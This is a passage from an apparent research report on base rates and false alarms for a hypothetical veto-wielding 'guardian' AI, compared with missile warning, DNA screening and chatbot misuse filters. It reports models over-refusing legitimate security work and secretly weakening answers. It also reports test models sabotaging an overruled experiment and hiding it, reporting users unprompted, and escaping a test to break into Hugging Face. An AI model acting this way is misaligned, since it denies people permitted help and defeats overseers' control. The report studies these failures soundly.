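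Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most of the newer machine learning systems for anomaly detection still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and only a rare exception reached 1 in 1,000. He estimated that anomaly detection had improved at most tenfold since Axelsson's paper two decades earlier, while the amount of data to screen had grown by much more.

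Erbacher applied such rates to a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, a real figure from 2011. That is about 120 million packets, the small units in which data travels, every hour. If 0.37% of them set off a false alarm, a good result for this kind of detector, there would be about 442,700 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

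The calculation probably overstates the work, since it counts each packet separately and software could merge the alarms from one connection. In practice, companies deal with far fewer alarms. Erbacher cites a survey by the security firm FireEye in which 37% of security executives at large companies said they received more than 10,000 alerts a month, or at least 14 an hour. About 52% of those alerts were false and 64% were redundant. Companies presumably don't keep software that produces more alarms than their staff can handle, but a product with fewer alarms may also miss more attacks.

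Erbacher found that some researchers use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false, and that others even use it to mean the share of attacks that the software misses.

Artificial test data can make a detector look more precise than it would be in use. In one data set that Erbacher mentions, 40% of the items were attacks. A detector with a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1% would have a precision of 98.5% on that data, but only 0.2% in Axelsson's office. Anyone testing a guardian before switching it on would face the same problem. They would have to simulate many catastrophes to measure its hit rate, so its precision would be far higher in the simulation than in the real world.

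### Nuclear early warning

Early warning of a missile attack is closest to the guardian's task in its stakes, and there are official counts of its false alarms. After several false alarms in 1979 and 1980, the US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the warning system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites looked for the heat of missile engines, and radars on the ground tracked the missiles themselves. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. The senators called balancing this sensitivity against false alarms a continuing problem.

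When a sensor picked up something odd, duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference. If the commander of North American air defence saw a possible threat, more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference. The last step was a missile attack conference with the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
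|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The possible threats occurred about once every four days. In *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) report 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, apparently excluding routine ones, and no more than two threat assessments in any year.

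No attack ever came, so every one of these alarms was false and nobody knows what the hit rate would have been. The record is too short to show that the true precision was zero. If the chance of a Soviet attack had been as high as 1% a year, then at 1979 rates about 1 in 200 threat assessment conferences and about 1 in 8,000 display conferences on possible threats would have concerned a real attack.

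The first of the four threat assessments, on 3 October 1979, began when a radar mistook part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Pentagon phoned William Odom, a White House military aide, to tell him of a launch off the Oregon coast. Odom later said he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

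On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a simulation for testing the computers had somehow got into the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off, though the president was not aboard. The Archive connects this alarm with a story that Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, told in his memoirs. In Gates's account, William Odom, the military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that 250 missiles were on their way, then rang again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

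The next fault first appeared on 28 May 1980. According to a declassified document at the National Security Archive, one command post's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and another's showed 9,000, too briefly for anyone to act. On 3 June, the screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip that had been replacing zeros with 2s in a routine message about the number of missiles. The same thing happened on 6 June, while technicians were trying to reproduce the fault.

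Hart and Goldwater found that staff at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The staff's reasons were that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers on the screen did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing very different numbers.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker that checked warnings from a new satellite system. His screens showed one American missile, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Petrov expected the United States to begin a war with a massive attack, so he decided that five missiles were not the start of one. A warning he confirmed would have gone on to the main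 early-warning command centre, so he was not the last safeguard.

Petrov was using a likelihood ratio, though he may not have thought of it that way. Five missiles were much less probable if the attack was real than if the satellite was faulty. The Americans in 1979 and 1980 could also compare one instrument with another. Both methods depend on knowing what a real attack would look like. They work quickly because a real launch leaves physical traces within minutes, but a guardian that stops a disaster months ahead has no launch to look for.

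Whether this record is reassuring depends partly on how much of it one attributes to luck. Hart and Goldwater thought the system as a whole had worked in June 1980, since people had corrected the machines' error, and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown warned Carter that a different malfunction might cause another false alert, but trusted "human safeguards" to contain it. The National Security Archive contrasts this with political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that a Soviet missile test at the same moment, or a political crisis, might have led officers to do something more dangerous.

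The procedures of the time support Sagan's worry about crises. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, on how the air defence command judged a warning. It gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a tense period the intelligence would already be positive, so one faulty sensor could have produced high confidence in a false alarm. It is reasonable to believe alarms more readily in a crisis, because an attack is more likely. But the base rate would still have been low, and a false alarm would have done the most harm then.

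### Orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders is the closest of the four to what a guardian might do every day. Biologists order DNA from companies that make any sequence on request, and someone could use that DNA to build a dangerous virus. Many of these companies therefore compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) points out that the overwhelming majority of uses are beneficial and that legitimate research often needs DNA from dangerous pathogens. For example, a vaccine developer could order the same sequence as an attacker.

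The best figures come from a test of SecureDNA, a free screening system, on more than 150,000 real sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had produced. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* gives the following results.

| Result of screening | Share of sequences |
|---|---|
| No match | 96% |
| Match that also occurs in unregulated sequences, so not flagged | 2.6% |
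| Match to a sequence in common laboratory use | 0.45% |
| Match to a controlled organism or human virus | 0.85% |

The last row amounts to nearly 1,300 sequences. About half came from unregulated human viruses that several companies had asked to hear about. Another 0.133% of all sequences, about 200, matched genes that come from regulated microbes but could not make another microbe more dangerous.

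No company or researcher appears to have published how many flagged orders turned out to be malicious. We can get a rough idea from Righetti's estimates, which imply about one attempted attack per century by a lone attacker or a very small group. If the whole world ordered only 150,000 sequences a year, which is surely far too low, a 0.85% flag rate would still produce about 127,500 flagged sequences per century. Even if the attacker's order contained ten of them, fewer than 1 in 10,000 flagged sequences would come from an attacker. This is a guess based on another guess, and it leaves out people planning lesser crimes, but the true share would have to be more than a thousand times higher to reach even 10%.

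Most of these flags are false alarms only in this report's sense. The software's designers wouldn't count them as mistakes, because the software is meant to detect dangerous sequences and the flagged order may well contain one.

A customer whose DNA order is flagged usually has to wait and do some paperwork. *Screening State of Play* (2024), which draws on 18 interviews with DNA companies and others in the field, describes the usual procedure. An employee reviews the flagged sequence, and the company then asks the customer for an export licence, or for evidence of a legitimate purpose and proper safety measures. The company then fills or refuses the order.

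Human review is the expensive part of screening DNA orders. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) describes the screening software as generally cheap, but says that reviewing flagged or ambiguous sequences usually requires highly skilled staff. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification* cites a cost of £0.95 per order for checking that customers are legitimate, for orders of DNA longer than 200 base pairs. If this is an average over all such orders, and orders are flagged as often as sequences were in the SecureDNA test (about 1 in 118), each flag costs at most about £110 to resolve. The true figure is probably lower, because companies also check customers whose orders raise no concern.

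At that price, companies can afford to review every flag even if nearly all are false alarms. If one flag in 10,000 stopped an attack, they would spend about £1.1 million on reviews for each attack prevented, which is very little compared with the damage from an epidemic. But this holds only because nearly all legitimate customers still get their DNA after review. If the software refused every order it flagged, it would block a great deal of research on vaccines and diagnostics.

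### Whether a better second test exists

A superintelligence might be far better than any of these detectors, so we can't use their error rates to estimate the guardian's. For half of the employees who fail the polygraph in the council's example to be spies, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.08% instead of 16%. That takes a d′ of 4 instead of 1.8, which would be hard to reach for a machine that measures sweat and heartbeats, but perhaps not for a superintelligence. However, better detectors wouldn't have made spies or missile attacks any more common. Catastrophic actions are probably much rarer than spies, and they would be just as rare if the guardian were perfect.

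The four cases also differ in whether people had a better test to use after the alarm. A DNA company can ask the customer, a security analyst can read the logs, and an officer who sees missiles on one screen can check the radar. These second tests are slower or more expensive than the first but better, and people can use them before doing anything irreversible. Polygraph examiners had no better test, and the CIA's officers spent years under suspicion.

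The guardian in this report vetoes actions without human review, and it isn't clear that adding a reviewer would help. A radar operator can correct a satellite because the radar supplies new evidence. If the guardian has already taken all the available evidence into account and reasons better than any human, a person who reviews the same evidence is more likely to add mistakes than to remove them. A useful second test would need new evidence, such as the result of a small, safe version of the experiment.

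Another advantage of missile warning was that people soon found out which alarms were false, because no missiles arrived. Engineers then looked for the fault. The Americans changed the format of the message that the bad chip had corrupted. The Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite with a different view of the American missile fields, so that reflected sunlight could not affect both at once. A DNA company that refuses an order may never learn whether the customer was dangerous, and a guardian would have the same problem after every veto.

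## What do the misuse filters on current AI models show?

The misuse filter on a chatbot is the nearest thing to a guardian AI in use today. AI companies worry that their best models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, so they run a second automatic system that checks each request and stops the model from answering if the request looks dangerous. The filter acts without a human reviewing the decision first, which makes it more like a guardian than the software that screens DNA orders is. But it only withholds an answer, and the user can still look elsewhere.

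### How a filter works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The filters are classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. The designers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. (This is separate from Anthropic's constitution for Claude's own behaviour.) The list for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many sample requests and answers of each kind, and the designers train the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer while the model is writing it and can cut it off partway.

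Each classifier scores the strength of the evidence for misuse and blocks anything above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the team first limited false alarms. On one collection of everyday conversations, for example, the filter could add at most half a percentage point to the model's own refusal rate. Within such limits, the team picked the threshold that caught the most attempted misuse.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version that uses less compute. A simple calculation on the model's internal activity screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute. The filter then combines the two scores. This works better than either stage alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes.

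### How often the filters block people

The first prototype filter that Sharma and colleagues tested refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. They had made it extremely strict for a trial in which they paid outsiders to try to get past it. They tested a later version, which covered chemical weapons, on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

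Cunningham and colleagues ran their version on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, from 1 December 2025. It ran in the background, so they could count its flags without blocking anyone. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but the new design can't account for the whole drop, because they also report a rate of only 0.073% for a filter of the old design.

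Anthropic used much broader filters when it launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, in June 2026. They covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw it on about 8% of the tasks in its main set of benchmarks. Presumably no benchmark task was part of a real attack, so all of those flags were false alarms.

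These percentages measure different things. A session can contain many queries, and it counts if even one of them is flagged. If a filter flagged 0.05% of queries at random, it would interrupt about 1% of 20-query sessions.

Anthropic expected Fable 5's filters to stop many harmless requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In signal detection terms, it lowered the threshold for blocking to reduce misses.

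Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its filters. Anthropic says the researchers got Fable to do only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company suspended access for everyone until 1 July and trained a new classifier, which stops the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding and debugging more often than before. The episode gave Anthropic a reason to keep the threshold low, because a single reported miss had taken the model off the market for over two weeks, while false alarms had led only to complaints.

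Some of the complaints were about a filter that users couldn't see. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to certain requests without telling the user. Anthropic wanted to limit help with developing advanced AI, and estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. Anthropic soon made the filter visible. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that a hidden filter can be narrower, with very few false positives, but that hiding it was "the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a filter also makes its false alarms harder to find, because the users affected don't know they have anything to report.

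In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology at first because good and bad uses are hard to tell apart. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The company rewrote the filter's rules to exempt more harmless uses, such as explaining lab results to patients, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Such a drop can come from a higher threshold or a larger d′, and the company describes some of both. It doesn't give the hit rate before and after, so outsiders can't tell whether the new filter also misses more misuse.

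The filters are still broad. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers versions up to Fable 5.2, tells users to expect frequent fallbacks to another model on cybersecurity and advises against using Fable for professional biology. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger one with text someone else wrote. Anthropic is adjusting the filters on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to factor in how trustworthy an account seems.

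### Whose work they block

An average over all traffic doesn't show how unevenly false alarms are distributed, because most people never ask a chatbot about toxins or malware. The chemical weapons filter that added 0.38 points on ordinary traffic wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. It flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a more general exam.

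*BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether AI models could screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Some models refused to screen many of the sequences.

| Model | Toxin stand-ins refused | Harmless sequences refused | Likelihood ratio of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 3.9 |

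Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused none. A likelihood ratio of 3.9 is very weak evidence. Half the sequences in this test were dangerous. If only one in a million were, a refusal by Opus 4.8 would raise the probability that a sequence was dangerous to about four in a million.

The most direct measurement of false alarms in cybersecurity comes from a competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests that the defenders had made to three AI models from 2024. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. They refused 18.9% of requests for help responding to an attack in progress and 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure. These refusals came from the models' own training,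 not a separate filter, and newer models may behave differently. The study also can't provide a hit rate, because none of the requests were malicious.

The models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they had permission and 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to distrust these statements because attackers often make them too. A claim of innocence is evidence of innocence only if honest people make it more often than dishonest people do.

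The same difficulty arose in a real emergency in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agent left a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that they could run on their own computers.

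Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and the study of malware among the benign uses that Fable's filters are not meant to block. By that standard, many of these refusals were probably false alarms.

The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models that had escaped from a test. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) writes that OpenAI had removed the models' safeguards for the test. The safeguards on commercial models therefore hindered the defenders and did nothing to stop the attack. Bianco argues that the switch delayed Hugging Face's response and that most organisations could not have made it so quickly. Hugging Face was milder in its criticism.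 It reported that AI had let it finish an analysis in hours that would usually take days, and it did not want people to treat the episode as an argument against safeguards.

### How many of the flags are right?

These rates alone don't show what share of the people a filter blocks are dangerous. That also depends on how many dangerous requests there are, and no AI company appears to have published an estimate.

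Suppose, for illustration, that one query in a million comes from someone trying to make a weapon. Out of 100 million queries, 100 would then be malicious. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured, the filter would flag 50,000. Even if it caught all 100 malicious queries, 99.8% of its flags would be false alarms.

The measured 0.05% includes every flag, right or wrong, so precision can't exceed the base rate divided by 0.05%. The table shows this upper limit for several assumed base rates.

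| Assumed share of malicious queries | Malicious queries per 100 million | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0.02% |

At least one query in 4,000 would have to be malicious for half the flags to be right. If the designers cut the filter's flags by 85% without missing any more malicious queries, as Anthropic hoped to do for biology, the limit in the third row would rise from 0.2% to 1.3%.

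A guardian would have even lower precision on the same requests, because most people who want to make a weapon would fail anyway. As with DNA screening, the filters' designers count fewer of the flags as mistakes. Anthropic intends to block advanced virology questions, so it counts a block as correct even when the filter stops a virologist working on a vaccine.

### Models that act on their own suspicions

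Many AI models now work as agents with access to a user's files and email. Besides refusing a request, such a model can report the user or interfere with the user's work, and several models have done so in tests.

Anthropic tested this with Petri, a tool that puts a model into a simulated workplace. Researchers gave each model a routine job, such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report it without permission, especially when their instructions gave them a lot of freedom and the company's leaders were involved. They sometimes did this even when the company's secret was clearly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea or making sweets with sugar. Anthropic suspects that the models were following patterns from stories. A secret memo about dumping something in the sea sounds like a scandal, much as Kahneman's shy and tidy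 Steve sounds like a librarian.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in newer models. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's capacity for introspection, and the project leader has overruled the objection. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 interfered in five, always openly. Altogether, the models interfered in about 100 of the 240 runs.

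In another scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a startup founder who was concealing a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run it correctly suspected fraud, passed the evidence to a lawyer, and later warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. In another run it helped him hide the payment. Lynch and colleagues were looking for scenarios that produce such failures, so their figures don't show how often models fail in these ways in ordinary use.

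Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out some of this behaviour. According to the lines that Lynch and colleagues quote, Claude should not deceive the people in charge of it or secretly sabotage the tasks they assign, and it should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In its account of the Petri tests, Anthropic explains why it doesn't want current models to report wrongdoing on their own initiative. It accepts that a report could in principle prevent great harm, but says that a model often sees only a limited or slanted part of the situation and misunderstands what it does see, and that a mistaken report could leak private information.

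The rarity of real catastrophes is another reason for restraint, and it is stronger for an AI model than for a human employee because so many of the plots a model encounters are staged. Cunningham and colleagues counted nearly 1.7 million queries in the trials of four versions of their filter, in which testers posed as people seeking information about weapons. If ten real attackers had each sent 1,000 queries to the same systems, only about one query in 170 would have come from a real attacker. The filter should stop testers, since the trial is meant to find out whether it would stop an attacker, but a model that called the police each time would nearly always be reporting a tester.

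Fiction and hoaxes have the same effect. A novelist may want help with a convincing plan for a villain who releases a plague. A prankster may write a fake confession, or someone may plant a forged document to get a colleague into trouble. Harmless actions that look dangerous usually do so by coincidence, but in these cases somebody has made the evidence resemble a catastrophe on purpose. The guardian therefore scores them about as high as real catastrophes and well above other harmless actions. Raising the threshold enough to let these cases through would also let real catastrophes through.

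A model could try to allow for this by considering whether a situation is real. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs in the introspection scenario. But a model that dismissed every apparent disaster as a test would miss the real ones. For example, OpenAI's models were trying to find the answers to a test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company.

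## Could a superintelligence be accurate enough to avoid the problem?

For half of a guardian's vetoes to be correct, its false alarm rate has to be about as small as the base rate. If one action in a million is catastrophic, the guardian can wrongly veto only about one harmless action in a million. None of the detectors described so far is that accurate, but a superintelligence might be. In the standard bell-curve model, that accuracy is easier to reach than it sounds.

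### How far apart the curves must be

Suppose the guardian also has to catch 99% of catastrophes. Half its vetoes are correct when hits and false alarms are equally common, so πs = (1 − π)f. If the base rate π is one in a million and the hit rate s is 0.99, the false-alarm rate f is about 0.99 in a million.

The threshold lies between the peaks of the two bell curves, so d′ is the sum of its distances from each. To keep false alarms this rare, the threshold must be 4.76 standard deviations above the average harmless action. To catch 99% of catastrophes, it must be 2.33 standard deviations below the average catastrophic one. In symbols,

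d′ = Φ⁻¹(1 − f) + Φ⁻¹(s) ≈ 4.76 + 2.33 ≈ 7.1

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, and for a guardian that has to be right in 99% of its vetoes instead of half.

| Base rate | d′ for half of vetoes correct | d′ for 99% of vetoes correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| 1 in a million | 7.1 | 7.9 |
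| 1 in a billion | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 1 in a trillion | 9.4 | 10.0 |

If catastrophes are one in a billion instead of one in a million, the required d′ rises by only about 1.2, because the tail of a bell curve shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−c²/2), where c is the position of the threshold. Since c is squared, each further step removes a larger share of the remaining false alarms. Moving the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts them to about a seventh, while moving it from 5 to 6 cuts them to about a 290th.

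A d′ of 7.1 is far beyond the polygraph's 1.8, but many weak clues can add up to it. If the errors in different clues are independent, the combined d′ grows with the square root of the number of clues. A test based on a single clue with a d′ of 1, with the threshold halfway between the peaks, is wrong in 31% of cases. Fifty such clues together have a d′ of about 7.1, and seventy have a d′ of about 8.4. A guardian that could see everybody's purchases, messages and laboratory records might have thousands of clues. On this model, a superintelligence could be far from omniscient and still be right in most of its vetoes.

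### When the tails are thicker

This result depends on the far edge of the harmless curve, which holds only one action in a million, and nobody knows the shape of that edge. A logistic curve, for instance, is hard to tell from a bell curve in ordinary data. About 2.3% of a bell curve lies more than two standard deviations above the average, compared with 2.6% of a logistic curve. But far from the centre, the logistic tail shrinks by the same factor with each further standard deviation, while the bell curve's tail shrinks by a larger factor each time.

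If the guardian's evidence followed logistic curves, a d′ of 7.1 would no longer be enough. With a hit rate of 99%, the guardian would wrongly veto about one harmless action in 4,000. At a base rate of one catastrophe in a million actions, only about 0.4% of its vetoes would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it would need a d′ of 10.2 at that base rate and 14 at one in a billion.

It would be worse still for the guardian if there were a floor under its false alarm rate, meaning a fixed share of harmless actions that look catastrophic to it however clever it is. If ε is that share, then even a guardian that catches every catastrophe has

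precision ≤ π / (π + (1 − π)ε)

Suppose one harmless action in 100,000 is misleading in this way. At a base rate of one catastrophic action in a million, the guardian makes about ten false vetoes for every correct one, so its precision can't exceed about 9%. At one in a billion, the limit is about 0.01%. Moving the two curves further apart doesn't help, because the misleading actions already fall among the catastrophic ones.

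Hoaxes and fiction that imitate a catastrophe could create such a floor. So could physically unpredictable outcomes, decisions people haven't made yet, and mistakes in the guardian's understanding of the world.

### Outcomes that nobody can predict

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, uses chaos theory to argue that physics limits what any intelligence can predict. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the classic example. After about ten days, a detailed simulation of the atmosphere does worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

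Better measurement helps little. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to arguments of this kind, says that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would therefore extend the prediction by only about four bounces. Perfect measurement is impossible, since quantum physics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms.

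A guardian would face a similar problem with a virus that might leak from a laboratory. The leak could die out after a few infections or grow into a pandemic, depending partly on who happens to stand next to whom. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable, so the guardian might know that exactly one such leak in a hundred would become a pandemic. But it still couldn't tell which one, so it would have to either accept 99 false alarms or miss the pandemic.

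*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that chaos can't rule out a machine that plans much better than humans, since humans already plan successfully in the same chaotic world. People can also control some systems that they can't predict. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough makes it stand upright. Readers made similar points in comments on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. One observed that an expert pinball player keeps the ball away from the more chaotic parts of the table. Another expected a good AI to make plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

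These replies are convincing about an AI that carries out its own plans, which is mostly what the debate is about. They are less convincing about a guardian, because other people choose the actions it judges. It can't keep the ball out of the chaotic region when somebody else is playing. A guardian that could redesign a risky experiment would be better off, but the one considered here can only stop it.

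How much chaos matters also depends on the kind of catastrophe. Whether a particular bomb will explode, and how powerfully, depends mostly on ordinary physics. The scientists at Castle Bravo were wrong about lithium, and a better physicist could have corrected them. For dangers like this, a superintelligence might have hardly any floor on its error rate.

### People who have not decided yet

Many catastrophes would also need a person to go through with a plan. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the case for unpredictability to the human brain. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, typically on a timescale of less than a second. When they do, even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would soon stop matching the original. According to the page, much human behaviour is still predictable, because some brain activity isn't chaotic and some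 of the chaos has stable statistics.

A guardian only needs to predict whether somebody will release the virus. It doesn't need to forecast their exact thoughts days ahead, which one commenter on LessWrong called "a crazy thing to expect anyway". But a single decision can be just as uncertain if the person is torn. Another commenter noted that people could deliberately make themselves unpredictable by basing their choices on high-quality randomness. If an attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to go ahead, a guardian that knew everything about the attacker beforehand would still be wrong half the time.

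Current AI models have difficulty predicting a bad act even when the person has already decided to commit it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests them on 1,000 short plans in areas such as academia, politics and cybersecurity, half of which end in something unethical. The model is given only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict how the plan ends. In one plan, an admissions committee publishes its criteria, revises how much each counts, and discusses which applicants suit which staff. Each step looks proper, but together they prepare for favouritism.

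The benchmark's main score, F1, combines hit rate and precision on a scale from 0 to 1. Human judges averaged 0.91, after the researchers removed a few who did very badly. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.84 when given all the preparatory steps, but only about 0.26 when given the first 40%. A superintelligence would surely do better with the same few steps. But an AI model wrote these plans around a hidden aim fixed from the start, whereas real people change their minds partway through.

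Suppose one in ten of the people who grow a dangerous virus with vague thoughts of using it would release it. If the guardian acts at that stage and can't foresee which of them will do so, nine in ten of its vetoes will be false alarms. It could wait until they are carrying the virus to a railway station, when their intentions are much clearer, but then it might be too late to stop them.

### Errors that repeat

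The Castle Bravo scientists would have made the same mistake about lithium-7 with every bomb that contained it. A guardian with a false belief about a family of viruses would likewise veto a harmless experiment every time someone proposed it.

Shared errors also undermine the hopeful calculation about combining clues. If the errors in any two clues have a correlation of ρ, and each clue alone has a d′ of 1, then the combined d′ cannot exceed 1/√ρ, no matter how many clues there are. A correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice, limits d′ to about 4.5. Reaching 7.1 requires a correlation below 0.02. The errors in thousands of clues from one person's life could easily be more correlated than that, especially when the same AI interprets all the clues.

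A superintelligence would probably have fewer false beliefs than people do, but greater ability doesn't automatically reduce every kind of error. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), from researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and UC Berkeley, found that more capable language models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, such as the number of infections in an epidemic.

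The pattern appeared in simulated epidemics and in real data on COVID-19, measles, housing markets and hyperinflation. The more capable models extrapolated the growth more aggressively, which raised the top end of their forecasts but barely moved the bottom end. Knowledge of the subject did not reliably correct this. The more capable models looked better when the same answers were scored with the usual forecasting tests, which measure only how well a model predicts whether a quantity will pass some level.

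A guardian with this habit would predict a pandemic from many outbreaks that were about to fade. The finding is about today's language models, and a superintelligence might well avoid the mistake. But a guardian that did have the habit would have trouble discovering it, since nobody sees what a vetoed action would have done.

### Forecasting compared with mathematics

AI's recent success in mathematics doesn't necessarily mean that a superintelligence could predict almost anything. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture about prime numbers dates from 1859 and is one of the Millennium Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

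AI solved a Millennium Problem after forecasters had said in the summer that it had only a 5% chance of doing so that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). One surprise proves little, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander adds that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

AI has also improved at forecasting, though so far only to about the level of the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' scores. The questions come partly from published data, such as share prices, and partly from prediction markets. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how well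 the humans would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems have therefore caught up only with a past record of human performance, since no humans were forecasting alongside them.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raised a different doubt about the same benchmark, ForecastBench. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current market price, so a forecaster can do fairly well by copying it. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. None had beaten the market price by more than luck could explain, and 442 had done worse.

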